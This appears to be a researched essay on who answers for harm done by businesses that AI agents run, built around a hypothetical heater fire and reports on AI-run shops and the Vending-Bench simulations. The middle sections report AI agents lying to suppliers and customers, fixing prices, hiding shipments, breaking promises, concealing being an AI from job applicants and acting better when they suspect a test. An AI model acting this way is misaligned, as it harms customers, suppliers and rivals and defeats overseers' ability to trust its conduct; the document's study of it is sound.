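# Accountability of businesses run by AI without human managers

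## What an AI-run firm is and what accountability requires

An AI-run firm is a business in which AI agents make the day-to-day decisions without routine human approval. An AI agent is software that takes in information about its surroundings, then chooses and carries out actions to pursue goals somebody has set. The agent or team of agents that makes a firm's decisions is its AI manager. Some businesses already work this way. At Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco that opened in April 2026, the agent Luna sets prices, decides on stock and hires staff, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026).

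Lawmakers in Delaware and Argentina are considering company forms for businesses run by AI without human managers, and critics want to know who would answer for the damage such a business did. Daniel Bensusán, an Argentine senator, warned in August 2026 that nobody would, as La Arena reported in *Bensusán cuestionó sociedades de IA* (2026). He feared these businesses would lack accountability, a relation in which an actor must explain its conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. In an ordinary firm there is always a person to summon, such as a director or a shop manager. When software makes the decisions, only some parts of that relation carry over easily.

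### Three kinds of firm

Talk of companies "run by AI" covers three arrangements, which raise different problems.

In an AI-advised firm, software makes recommendations and a person decides whether to follow them. A buyer for a chain of shops who accepts the order quantities suggested by a forecasting program still places the order, and the law treats it as the buyer's act. Such a firm is not AI-run, although the distinction is not sharp, since someone who approves three hundred recommendations a day without reading them is deciding in name only.

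In an AI-run firm with a human owner, software makes the decisions and the owner takes the profit. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a startup whose founder uses a team of AI agents instead of hiring staff. One agent scrapes websites for market research, another searches patent databases for prototype ideas, and a third prepares revenue forecasts for investors. No human oversees the agents after the founder's first instructions. The scraping may breach the websites' terms of service, the prototype may infringe a patent, and the forecasts may amount to fraud. The founder is easy to identify but did not choose any of these acts.

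An ownerless firm has no human owner or manager. John Nay, who runs the company Norm Ai, argued in *Science* in 2023 that nothing in the law of several US states clearly prevents an AI agent from operating a company on its own, a point that Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) recall in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. Benedict (2025), in *What if Organizations Ran Themselves?*, imagines an investment business whose agents buy stakes in a dozen companies in one morning and then trade illegally on what they learn. This business has owners, but nobody can find them because they have used blockchain technology to stay anonymous. Benedict also expects that an AI system with enough resources could one day found such an organisation without people. According to Benedict, regulators rely on three assumptions: that they can identify whoever makes the decisions, that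 they can compel those decision-makers to obey, and that enforcement happens inside a jurisdiction. An investigator cannot tell at first whether a firm's owner is hidden or absent, though a search can succeed only if the owner exists.

### The heater

In a hypothetical example, a company with one owner sells household goods online. The owner put in $50,000, gave an AI manager the goal of running the shop at a profit, and looks at the bank balance once a month. The AI manager picks the products, sets the prices and answers customers' messages. In November it adds a portable electric heater, which sells well. Over three weeks nine customers write that the heater overheats, and one attaches a photograph of a scorched carpet. The AI manager refunds all nine and keeps the heater on sale, and no human in the business reads any of the complaints. In December a heater from the shop starts a fire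 in a tenth customer's flat.

The company is a legal person, so it has rights and duties of its own, separate from those of the people behind it. It owns the stock and signs the contract with the supplier, and the tenth customer would sue it. Legal personhood is a technical status and implies nothing about consciousness or moral worth. AI agents do not have it. As Kolt points out, an agent can still act in ways that would be a crime or a civil wrong if a human did the same, so in practice it can obey the law or break it. But the tenth customer cannot sue the AI manager, which has no money of its own to pay a claim.

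A company's owners receive its profits. They are called shareholders in a corporation and members in a limited liability company, which is a simpler and more flexible form. In a corporation, the shareholders elect directors, who supervise the business and appoint managers to run it from day to day. In a small company, one person may fill all these roles. The heater shop has an owner but no human manager. Delaware's draft law would recognise this arrangement by defining the "manager" as an AI agent that the owner designates.

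Limited liability is the rule that owners do not have to pay a company's debts with their own money. Suppose the fire did $400,000 of damage and the company has $60,000. The customer can take the $60,000. The owner loses her investment but keeps her house and savings, and the customer or the customer's insurer bears the remaining $340,000. The rule lets people invest in a business without risking everything they own. Courts and statutes make exceptions, mainly where an owner has used the company to commit fraud or otherwise abused the corporate form.

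Directors and managers control property that belongs to others, so the law places them under a fiduciary duty, a duty to act with loyalty and care for another's interests. For instance, a manager may not steer the company's contracts to a relative for private gain or sign a large contract without looking into it. Directors and managers owe this duty to the company and its owners. Contract law, negligence law and product-safety rules protect customers. A human manager who kept the heater on sale might therefore breach one duty to the tenth customer and a different one to the owner.

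### Responsibility, liability and accountability

Everyday speech uses these three words almost interchangeably, and scholars are not much more consistent. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, cite a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations, which found 113 different conceptions of the term. The differences between the three words matter here because an AI-run firm can satisfy one and fail the others.

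A person is morally responsible for an act if it is fitting to blame or praise them for it. This usually requires that they knew, or should have known, what they were doing and could have done otherwise. Causing something is not enough. Cranefield and Oren repeat an example from the political scientist Melvin Dubnick about someone who leaves a seat empty on a bus. That person may be causally responsible for the marriage of the two people who end up sitting side by side, but nobody will call them to account for it.

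Liability is a legal duty to pay or undergo punishment, and it can exist without moral fault. In many US states, a shop that sells a defective product must compensate an injured buyer even if nobody in the shop could have known of the defect. The heater company may therefore owe the tenth customer money whether or not anyone deserves blame. Conversely, a friend of the owner who saw the complaints and kept quiet might deserve blame but owe nothing.

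Accountability requires someone else to ask for an explanation after the act, whereas moral responsibility can be a private matter of conscience. Accountability does not require wrongdoing. A treasurer who presents clean accounts to the annual meeting is fully accountable.

### Bovens's account, step by step

Much of the recent work on accountability and AI starts from a definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union and disliked the broad use of "accountable" to mean that an agency behaves well. He proposed a narrower sense that an observer could check: "a relationship between an actor and a forum", in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

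The steps are easiest to see if the heater shop has a human manager.

1. There is an actor, here the manager. An organisation can also be the actor.
2. There is a forum, the person or body to which the actor owes the account. It might be a superior, a court, an audit office or a journalist. Here it is a product-safety inspector.
3. The actor informs the forum and justifies what it did. The manager hands over the complaints and says why the heater stayed on sale. The manager has to do this, and has to do it for this inspector; a press release would not count.
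4. The forum questions and judges. The inspector asks why nine refunds did not lead to a recall, finds the answer poor, and concludes that the manager broke the rules.
5. The actor may face consequences. These can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a ruined reputation. Another body may impose them, as when an ombudsman exposes a failure and parliament acts on it.

Scholars have disputed whether the last step belongs in the definition. Bovens includes it, arguing that the possibility of sanctions separates being held to account from merely supplying information. The possibility is enough because actors who expect a bad judgement often change course beforehand. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) finds the same structure in Magna Carta. Clause 61 let four barons take a grievance to the king and demand redress. A body of twenty-five had the right to back that demand with force,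 without which the four could only have petitioned him.

Transparency and control are related to accountability but fall outside the definition. If the shop published every complaint on its website, a forum would have useful material, but nobody would yet have had to justify anything. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) reports that those who apply Bovens's work to software also consider transparency necessary but not sufficient. Control differs from accountability because it includes orders and incentives that come before the act. An owner who instructs the AI manager never to sell heaters is controlling it, but no one has given an account. *LAAF* (2026), a later framework for applications built on language models, adds the standards for judging conduct as a separate element. This is sensible because the inspector cannot say whether nine complaints were enough without some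 rule about when a seller must withdraw a product.

### Where software strains the account

With an AI manager again running the shop, the inspector can still obtain the messages and compare the shop's conduct with the rules. The forum can therefore still do its work of judgement fairly well.

Explanation is harder. An inspector can question an AI manager built on a language model at any length, so Kun's claim that people often cannot question today's AI or enter into a discussion with it is too strong here. But each answer is a new output of the same system, and nothing guarantees that it describes the process that kept the heater on sale. Kun also writes that the inner workings of much AI are opaque even to professionals, and this still applies, because the inspector would have little means of checking the AI manager's fluent answers. *Follow the Norm* (2026) notes that human-like design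 encourages users to treat AI systems as accountable persons, so a customer who receives a courteous apology from the AI manager may believe that somebody has taken responsibility for the heater.

Cranefield and Oren are more hopeful about the dialogue. They describe a fictional earthquake in which a human operator supervises relief robots and one delivery arrives hours late. The operator asks the delivery robot why, and learns that it ran into an obstacle missing from its map. It had not requested a new survey because its rules allowed one only when the map was at least a day old, and the map was two hours old. The operator lowers the minimum age to one hour. Nobody is penalized, but the system improves, which they regard as a main purpose of accountability. However, the robots in the story report their reasons truthfully, which is in doubt in the heater's case.

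Consequences are the hardest part of accountability to apply to an AI manager. A human manager can lose a salary, a career or, in grave cases, liberty, and the prospect of losing them influences the manager's behaviour before anything goes wrong. An AI manager has none of these to lose. Cranefield and Oren argue that a rational software agent will prioritise the goals for which it is accountable to avoid sanctions. This holds only if its designers have made it take sanctions into account when it makes choices, so the deterrent effect that fear of punishment has on a person must come from the agent's design.

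Cranefield and Oren list four remedies, drawn from research on public services: fixing the failure, punishing those responsible, compensating the victim, and guaranteeing that the failure will not recur. Some of these do not require anyone to suffer. For example, correcting an AI manager or switching it off may prevent a repetition. Compensation requires an actor that has assets, and punishment requires one that has something to lose. Kun's solution is to let the forum question a responsible party about the AI. In the heater shop, that would presumably be the owner, who can explain why she set the business up as she did, but not a decision she never saw.

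Large organisations run by people have long posed a related difficulty, which Bovens discusses as the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell whom to blame. A forum can hold to account the organisation itself, the person at the top, every member equally, or each individual according to their part. The last three options require officials inside the organisation. The heater shop has none, so a forum can only hold the company itself to account or look for people outside the daily running of the business.

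The heater case leaves several questions open. Would the AI agents now in use keep selling the heater, or would they withdraw it? Can the company itself deserve blame, or can it only owe money? If people must answer, they could include the owner, the developer of the AI model, whoever set it up as a shop manager and the maker of the heater, but none of them decided to keep selling it after the ninth complaint. Does the company's legal form matter, and how much may an owner leave unread before her ignorance becomes a fault of her own? The inspector needs to know what records the shop should have kept and who should have checked them. The tenth customer might ask whether the shop had to tell buyers about the complaints, or that no human was running the shop. Who pays for the flat, and would a fine on the company change how its AI manager handles the next batch of complaints? Could someone have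 built the shop to withdraw the heater even when selling it was more profitable and nobody would have noticed?

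## How AI agents have behaved when running businesses

The best evidence on how an AI manager would handle complaints about a product comes from a few small businesses that AI agents have run since 2025, and from simulations of such businesses. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates the safety of AI systems, was involved in almost all of them. Most of the live businesses have lost money through mistakes and misplaced generosity. In the simulations, newer models earn far more, but several have lied to suppliers, withheld refunds or fixed prices.

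### Project Vend

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic let one of its Claude models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on the staff's messaging platform. Andon Labs restocked the shelves and, without the agent's knowledge, also acted as the wholesaler.

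Claudius found suppliers for unusual products and refused orders for sensitive ones, but otherwise it ran the shop poorly. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it replied that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. After a joke request for a tungsten cube made the cubes popular, it quoted prices without looking up its costs and sold them at a loss. Customers also talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods. When an employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff 25% off although they made up 99% of its customers, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

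At the end of March, the agent reported a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. The next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It returned to normal after writing notes about an imaginary meeting with security staff. Anthropic could not work out what triggered the episode.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of a shop run by an AI agent, first using Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The agent now had a web browser and software for tracking customers and orders, and it could see what each item had cost. Anthropic gave it no means of payment, so a person still had to approve every purchase, and in that respect the shop was not entirely AI-run. The business expanded to two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. Weekly losses became rare.

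Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an agent named Seymour Cash, to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. Requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before quoting them worked better, which Anthropic described as rediscovering that "bureaucracy matters".

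Twice the agents came close to breaking the law. In one case, an engineer proposed setting the price in advance for a large quantity of onions in January. Both agents were ready to go ahead with a contract for 400 pounds until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. In the other case, after someone reported shoplifting, Claudius offered that person $10 an hour to work as a security guard. The offer was well below California's minimum wage, and Claudius had no authority to hire anyone. Both times, a staff member noticed the problem and the agents backed down. The agents were eager to agree and did not apply the relevant rules, but they do not appear to have been trying to profit from breaking the law.

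Staff exploited that eagerness. One of them persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the new chief executive, and the agent eventually declared that a human employee called Mihir had been elected to the post. The project's overseers had to reinstate Cash.

Anthropic then handed control of Claudius to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who tried the set-ups from both phases. The machine in their newsroom began with $1,000, and the agent bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. The reporters persuaded it to give things away, including the console, in what Il Sole 24 Ore calls a sort of socialist revolution, and the business went bankrupt.

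Office vending has gone better since. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven machines at AI and related companies, with more than $14,000 in sales. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, which builds the machines, said he did not think humans could do much better than the one at Anthropic. The article also describes a test by about 25 *Fortune* journalists, who had no such interest in the machines. They set out to trick Vendo, an Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for a conference. Vendo refused to buy firearms and rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper that named senior *Fortune* staff. But under dozens of simultaneous requests, it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made, then ordered everything the night before the conference.

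### A shop, a café and fifteen websites

Andon Market, Luna's shop in San Francisco, is a larger undertaking. Andon Labs gave the agent, which runs on Claude models, a $100,000 budget and a three-year lease. Luna deals with suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and stock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). No human gave prior approval for decisions such as ordering tinned seafood and greeting cards, making art consignment deals and changing the staff rota, according to *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the agent's name. However, *AI runs this store* mentions human oversight of major decisions. Andon Labs also legally employs the two full-time workers Luna hired and guarantees their pay.

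Some of Luna's mistakes have been harmless, such as the excess candle order described in Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). *An AI built a boutique with $100,000* reports that a scheduling error left the shop without staff on its opening weekend. Luna's treatment of job applicants is more troubling. According to a summary of Andon Labs' *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, Luna did not tell some of them that it was an AI when it judged that doing so would hurt its chances of hiring them. Nobody had tricked it into withholding this.

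Luna repeatedly warned a worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts and then recommended dismissal, and humans reviewed and carried out the decision, according to Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*. Newspapers overstated Luna's role when they reported in August 2026 that it had fired the worker. Luna had written a policy on lateness and then forgotten it, according to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. Because humans reviewed the dismissal, a worker who wanted to contest it could question one of them, which the tenth customer of the heater shop could not do.

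According to the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the shop had no customers and was losing money fast by September. Luna wrote in a post, "If this store fails, it's my failure", but Andon Labs put up the money and will bear the loss.

The company also runs a café in Stockholm through an agent called Mona, which received a lease, a budget and full authority over operations. After two weeks, PYMNTS ran the headline *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), and the café later passed an inspection by the Swedish labour authorities. But Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that by November most days brought fewer than ten purchases, and that on many days the fees for running the model equalled or exceeded the takings. Novelty probably explains much of the early trade.

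AI agents have done no better with businesses they invented themselves. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google devised fifteen small online businesses and tried to sell to the public. One offers funeral programmes printed the same day, and another offers translations by the next morning. By early December 2026 the fifteen businesses had made twelve sales in total, and each had lost between $18 and $503.

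### Vending-Bench

Simulations let researchers run a simulated year of business quickly, repeat it, and read everything the agent wrote. The first version of Andon Labs's simulated vending machine dates from February 2025. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but that every model had runs that collapsed. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders, or fell into long "meltdown" loops from which they rarely recovered. The collapses did not coincide with the model's working memory filling up, so lack of memory does not seem to explain them.

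Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version, is harsher. An agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It finds suppliers, bargains with them by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for its location. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. Under its instructions, the agent will be "judged solely" on its bank balance at the end of the year.

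Profits have risen quickly under these rules, but the February 2026 results also involved misconduct. Claude Opus 4.6 finished well ahead of its rivals. Andon Labs's list of what it did along the way, repeated by Inc., includes fixing prices, taking advantage of a desperate competitor, and lying to suppliers about exclusivity and to customers about refunds. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* recounts that the agent agreed to refund a customer for an expired chocolate bar and then backed out.

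Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported newer results in September. The table shows average final balances from the company's results and the conduct it observed, both in these solo runs and in the Arena, a competitive version where several agents run machines at the same location.

| Model | Average balance after a year | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
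| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it had not paid for; sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games; invented supplier quotes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; hid duplicate shipments; refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers; refused refunds; never colluded |
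| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Fixed prices; lied to suppliers and customers |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted true prices to suppliers; never accepted collusion |

Language models often misremember figures, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from at that moment, or if the model's written reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. In one clear case, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its last distributor had charged those lower prices. In another, from a different run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda and had asked for a price of $1.00 and been refused. It then told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and that supplier matched the invented price.

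Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of concealing duplicate shipments into its notes. This is worse than a single lie, because an agent consults its notes repeatedly over the year. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids while building its balance of $11,182, a record at the time.

GPT-6 Sol sold snacks that it had promised to pull from sale, which is the behavior here most similar to the heater case. An agent that breaks such a promise about snacks might also break one about a fire hazard. But it might treat the two differently, because a scorched carpet is a much clearer warning than anything a vending machine is likely to produce.

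The table does not show clearly whether misconduct raises profits. Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, behaved better than earlier Claude models and earned less, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Unlike Opus 5, Opus 5.5 took no part in cartels, and it earned less. But GPT-6 Astra, the most profitable model, told no lies. Each model had only five or six runs, and results varied widely between them, so small differences in the balances mean little. Astra's result does show that an agent can do very well at this task honestly.

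### Price-fixing

Two papers from 2024 set the pattern for testing whether AI agents would break laws that govern businesses. *Chat Bankman-Fried*, by Biancotti and colleagues, put language models in charge of a simulated financial firm that could pay its debts with its customers' money, and found that some models were much more likely to do so than others. The second paper concerned pricing. In the United States, the Sherman Act makes it a crime for competitors to agree to keep prices up. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, had models set prices in a simulated market, and prices settled above the competitive level although nobody had told the models to collude.

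Those pricing agents never made an explicit agreement, but agents in the Arena can email one another, and some newer models have used email to form explicit cartels. In one game in July 2026, the agents were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, the others agreed, and it promptly cut its own price to $2.14, according to Reece (2026), quoting the news site TechCrunch. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 broke eleven agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol two and the Chinese model Kimi K3 one. After Opus 5 abandoned one pact with Kimi K3, it didn't disclose this for a week, while both rivals undercut Kimi K3. Opus 5 also became a wholesaler without being told to, and offered competitors bulk discounts if they let it set their retail prices.

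AI agents have sometimes engaged in such conduct after recognising that it was illegal. The clearest evidence concerns an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, which took part in price-fixing in 9 of 12 runs of another Andon Labs simulation, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes the model's reasoning in one run, where it first rejected price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but later considered proposing a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". Yet Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids offences that are easy to detect more than those that do serious harm. If so, a firm run by such a model would need the closest monitoring for the offences that are hardest to detect. However, a single refusal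 is weak evidence for this, and the model's training data may just have contained more warnings against fraud than against cartels.

Collusion has since become less common. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected it about thirty times, and GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 did not collude either. All three still lied to suppliers, so a model that stops one kind of wrongdoing may continue another.

### Incompetence, manipulation and wrongdoing

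These failures have different causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Much of what went wrong in the live businesses was incompetence. Claudius sold cubes below cost, Luna forgot its own rules on lateness, and Vendo recorded purchases that it had not made. Better models, better tools and fixed procedures help, as the second phase of Project Vend showed. Petersson also told *Fortune* that the agents do best when the operation is simple, so an owner can help by giving an AI manager a narrow job. Threatening the agent with a penalty would achieve little here, because it was already trying to get these things right.

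Owners need to limit what an agent can give away, because customers can manipulate it. Anthropic traced many of Claudius's troubles to its training as a helpful assistant, which led it to make decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". The *Wall Street Journal*'s reporters emptied the machine without needing any technical skill. Vendo refused the forged letter, which suggests that newer agents are harder to fool, but a shop open to the public will meet more determined people than journalists at a conference. A cap on discounts that the agent cannot lift would protect the owner's money however persuasive the customer was, and so would a rule that a person must confirm any change in who holds authority.

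Neither kind of remedy would have stopped Opus 5.5 from inventing its price history. The agent had the true prices and nobody was deceiving it. It lied because a lower price served the goal in its instructions. "Deliberate" here means that the agent's own text contains the true fact or the legal rule and the agent acts against it for gain, and implies nothing about the agent's inner life. An owner can choose a model with a better record, write a goal that does not reward profit alone, and have someone read the agent's messages. Making the agent more capable does not solve the problem, since GPT-6 Sol earned 50% more than GPT-5.6 Sol and was also the first GPT model that Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers.

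The heater could fall under either the first heading or the last. Perhaps the AI manager handled each complaint as a separate refund and never connected the nine. Or perhaps it noted the danger in its reasoning, and then the sales figures. In either case, customers would see the same nine refunds and the same heater on sale. If the manager missed the pattern, the shop needs a procedure that counts safety complaints, but a manager that had noted the danger may find a way around that procedure.

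### Limits of the evidence

Agents may realise that they are in a simulation. When Fable 5 considered not paying a customer, it reasoned that "customers are part of the simulation anyway". A model that reasons like this may behave better with real people. Petersson replies that nobody has established that models can tell a benchmark from a real business as reliably as people tell a video game from life. The disagreement matters a great deal for Opus 5, because Anthropic announced at its release that it had the lowest rate of deception among the company's recent models, and Andon Labs published very different findings a few days later.

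AI agents can also behave better when they know they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick, tentative experiment on tasks with a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when an added line said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The tasks were not business decisions, but the result is a reason to be cautious about good behaviour in simulations. Awareness of a test may also affect profits. On Vending-Bench 2, the same model recalled the paper describing the benchmark and suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a set-up. It placed only small orders, bargained weakly and came twelfth, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026).

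The simulation's instructions also focus on profit more narrowly than most owners would, and Andon Labs's description of it mentions suppliers, customers and weather but no inspector, court or fine. The results therefore show what some models do when profit is the only measure of success. They provide little evidence of how the same models would respond to a threat of punishment, or to an owner who told them to obey the law. The counts of lies also lack a human comparison. Human buyers bluff about rival suppliers' quotes too, and an AI manager may be no worse.

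The live trials avoid some of these problems but have others. Claudius's customers were mostly Anthropic employees who enjoyed provoking it, and at Andon Market the experimenters guarantee wages and review any dismissal. Such safeguards are right for an experiment, but they remove the situations in which an unsupervised firm would do the most harm. The businesses are also too small to reveal rare faults. At ten sales a day, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 sales would take nearly three years to appear, and the café in Stockholm usually makes fewer than ten sales a day.

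## Whether the firm itself can be morally responsible

People blame companies as readily as they blame one another. When the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel in 1987, almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found very poor safety standards throughout the operating company, Townsend Thoresen, but the law held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) takes this example from the philosopher Philip Pettit. List and Pettit both argue that the company itself can be responsible in such a case.

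The heater shop has no crew or managers to share the blame, but it also has nobody who could feel blamed. It owes the tenth customer whether or not it is morally responsible, since a firm can be liable without being morally at fault. The inspector still has reason to ask whether the shop could have known better or is just a dangerous arrangement that people set going. The shop could deserve punishment only if it could have known better, though a fine might be useful in either case.

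### French's argument

The modern debate goes back to the philosopher Peter French's 1979 paper "The Corporation as a Moral Person". French reasoned that to hold someone accountable for an event is to say that they caused it by doing something intentionally. A company can therefore be accountable only if it has intentions of its own, not just those of someone who works there.

French located a company's intentions in what he called the corporate internal decision structure. This consists of the organisation chart, which sets out who decides what, and a set of rules, mostly contained in company policy, for recognising a decision as the company's own. In French's example, three executives decide whether Gulf Oil should join a uranium cartel. Each may have private motives, such as a hope of promotion. But if they follow the procedure and the decision fits company policy, the same event can also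 be truly described as Gulf Oil joining the cartel for its own reasons. Under that description the company acted intentionally, and French concluded that it was a member of the moral community.

The heater shop also has a decision structure, though a tiny one. The owner is at the top, the AI manager makes every decision below her, and the only policy is to run the shop at a profit. Stocking the heater and keeping it on sale both fit that policy. But some of what an AI manager might do would not count as the firm's act. For example, Claudius had no authority to hire a security guard for Anthropic's office shop, so on French's account its offer of the job was not the shop's act.

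However, even a chess program passes this test, because it pursues an aim under fixed rules. Nobody blames the program for its moves, so an account of moral responsibility has to explain what an agent needs besides intentions.

### Three conditions, tried on the heater shop

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit give an account of how a group can be an agent. On their minimal definition, an agent represents how things are, has goals for how they should be, and can act on both. List accepts that even a thermostat can meet this description. He counts firms and states as real agents because social scientists cannot explain their behaviour without treating them as such. Economists, for example, model a firm as a single agent that maximises its expected profit. Spiegel's *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (2026) questions whether groups really exist, and contrasts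 group agency with a picture of individuals who synchronise their intentions. On that picture, an AI-run firm would presumably be a worse candidate for agency than an ordinary company, because it has hardly any individuals in it.

Moral responsibility requires more than minimal agency. On List and Pettit's account, an agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge its options as right or wrong, which includes having access to the evidence needed to do so, and has the control needed to choose between them. List later made having the relevant information, or at least reasonable access to it, a separate condition.

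The heater shop faced a morally significant choice, because it could keep the heater on sale or withdraw it, and customers' homes were at risk. This is true even if the AI manager treated the nine complaints as separate refunds and never considered a recall. Reasonable access to the facts is enough, and all nine messages were in the same inbox, one of them with a photograph of a scorched carpet. If the shop's software had deleted each complaint once the refund went through, the AI manager could not have seen the pattern, and whoever set the software up that way would be to blame instead.

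The capacity to judge is harder to assess. Current language models can produce moral judgements on request, and almost any of them would advise a shopkeeper to stop selling a heater after nine reports of overheating. But List requires that an agent can also be guided by its judgements. Claude Fable 5 seems to fail this requirement, because it called price-fixing unethical in one of Andon Labs's simulations and later considered a disguised version of it. But people also act against their better judgement without losing the capacity for it, so a more informative test is whether an agent's judgements affect its conduct over many cases. The record on this is mixed. Claude Opus 5.5 repeatedly rejected collusion but lied to suppliers. Its moral judgement apparently guided it in one part of the business but not in another, as is the case for many human traders.

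Pettit's *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation* reaches the same conclusion about companies with a shorter argument. It argues that corporations are fit to be held responsible because they are conversable agents, meaning that others can challenge them with reasons and get reasons back. An AI manager that runs on a language model is easier to talk to than most companies, but its replies may not guide its actions. GPT-6 Sol, for example, promised to withdraw some stock and then sold it. If an agent's replies don't affect what it does next, customers can converse with it only as journalists do with a press office, which answers questions but doesn't decide what the company does.

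List's control condition requires that the agent could have done otherwise and that its own attitudes, rather than something like a muscle spasm, made the difference. The AI manager could have removed the heater from the website with one command. The owner set its goal, but that goal did not require the shop to sell this heater, and shareholders also expect human directors to make a profit.

Chance is a more serious complication, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. The same nine complaints might lead to a withdrawal on one run and not on the next. If an investigator gave the AI manager the same messages a hundred times and it kept selling the heater in 95 of the runs, the decision reflected a settled disposition. If it did so in only 50, luck played a large part in the fire, and the shop would resemble a person who had tossed a coin over a safety question.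 Deciding that way is also a fault, though perhaps more the fault of whoever designed the process. Nobody can rerun a human board's decision like this, so the control condition may be easier to test in an AI-run firm than in other firms.

### The discursive dilemma

The shop passes these tests only because its AI manager does, so the firm itself may add nothing. List and Pettit's best-known argument that a group can have a view of its own comes from a puzzle about voting. The puzzle could arise here if the owner replaced the single AI manager with three modules that decide by majority. Company policy requires a recall if and only if the fault is real and the harm is serious.

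| | The fault is real | The harm is serious | Recall the heater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Module B | Yes | No | No |
| Module C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each module's judgments are consistent, but the majority votes accept both premises and reject the recall that follows from them under company policy, an inconsistency known as the discursive dilemma.

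If a share *a* of the voters accepts the first premise and a share *b* accepts the second, the share who accept both can be as low as *a* + *b* − 1. Here that is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1, or one third. A majority for the recall is certain only if *a* + *b* is more than 3/2, so with three voters, at least one premise needs unanimous support. More premises make the problem worse. List describes three judges who must decide whether the defendant did something, whether a contract prohibited it, and whether the contract was valid. Each judge answers yes to a different pair of questions. A majority therefore answers yes to each question, although every judge thinks the defendant is not liable.

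The shop needs a procedure that avoids the contradiction. If the modules vote on the premises and the shop derives its decision from the results, it recalls the heater even though two of its three modules were against a recall. If they vote only on the recall, the heater stays on sale. The shop could not coherently justify that second outcome to an inspector, because most of its modules believe that the fault is real and most believe that the harm is serious. A group that has to justify its conduct therefore has a reason to derive its conclusions from its members' votes on the premises, even when most members disagree with the result.

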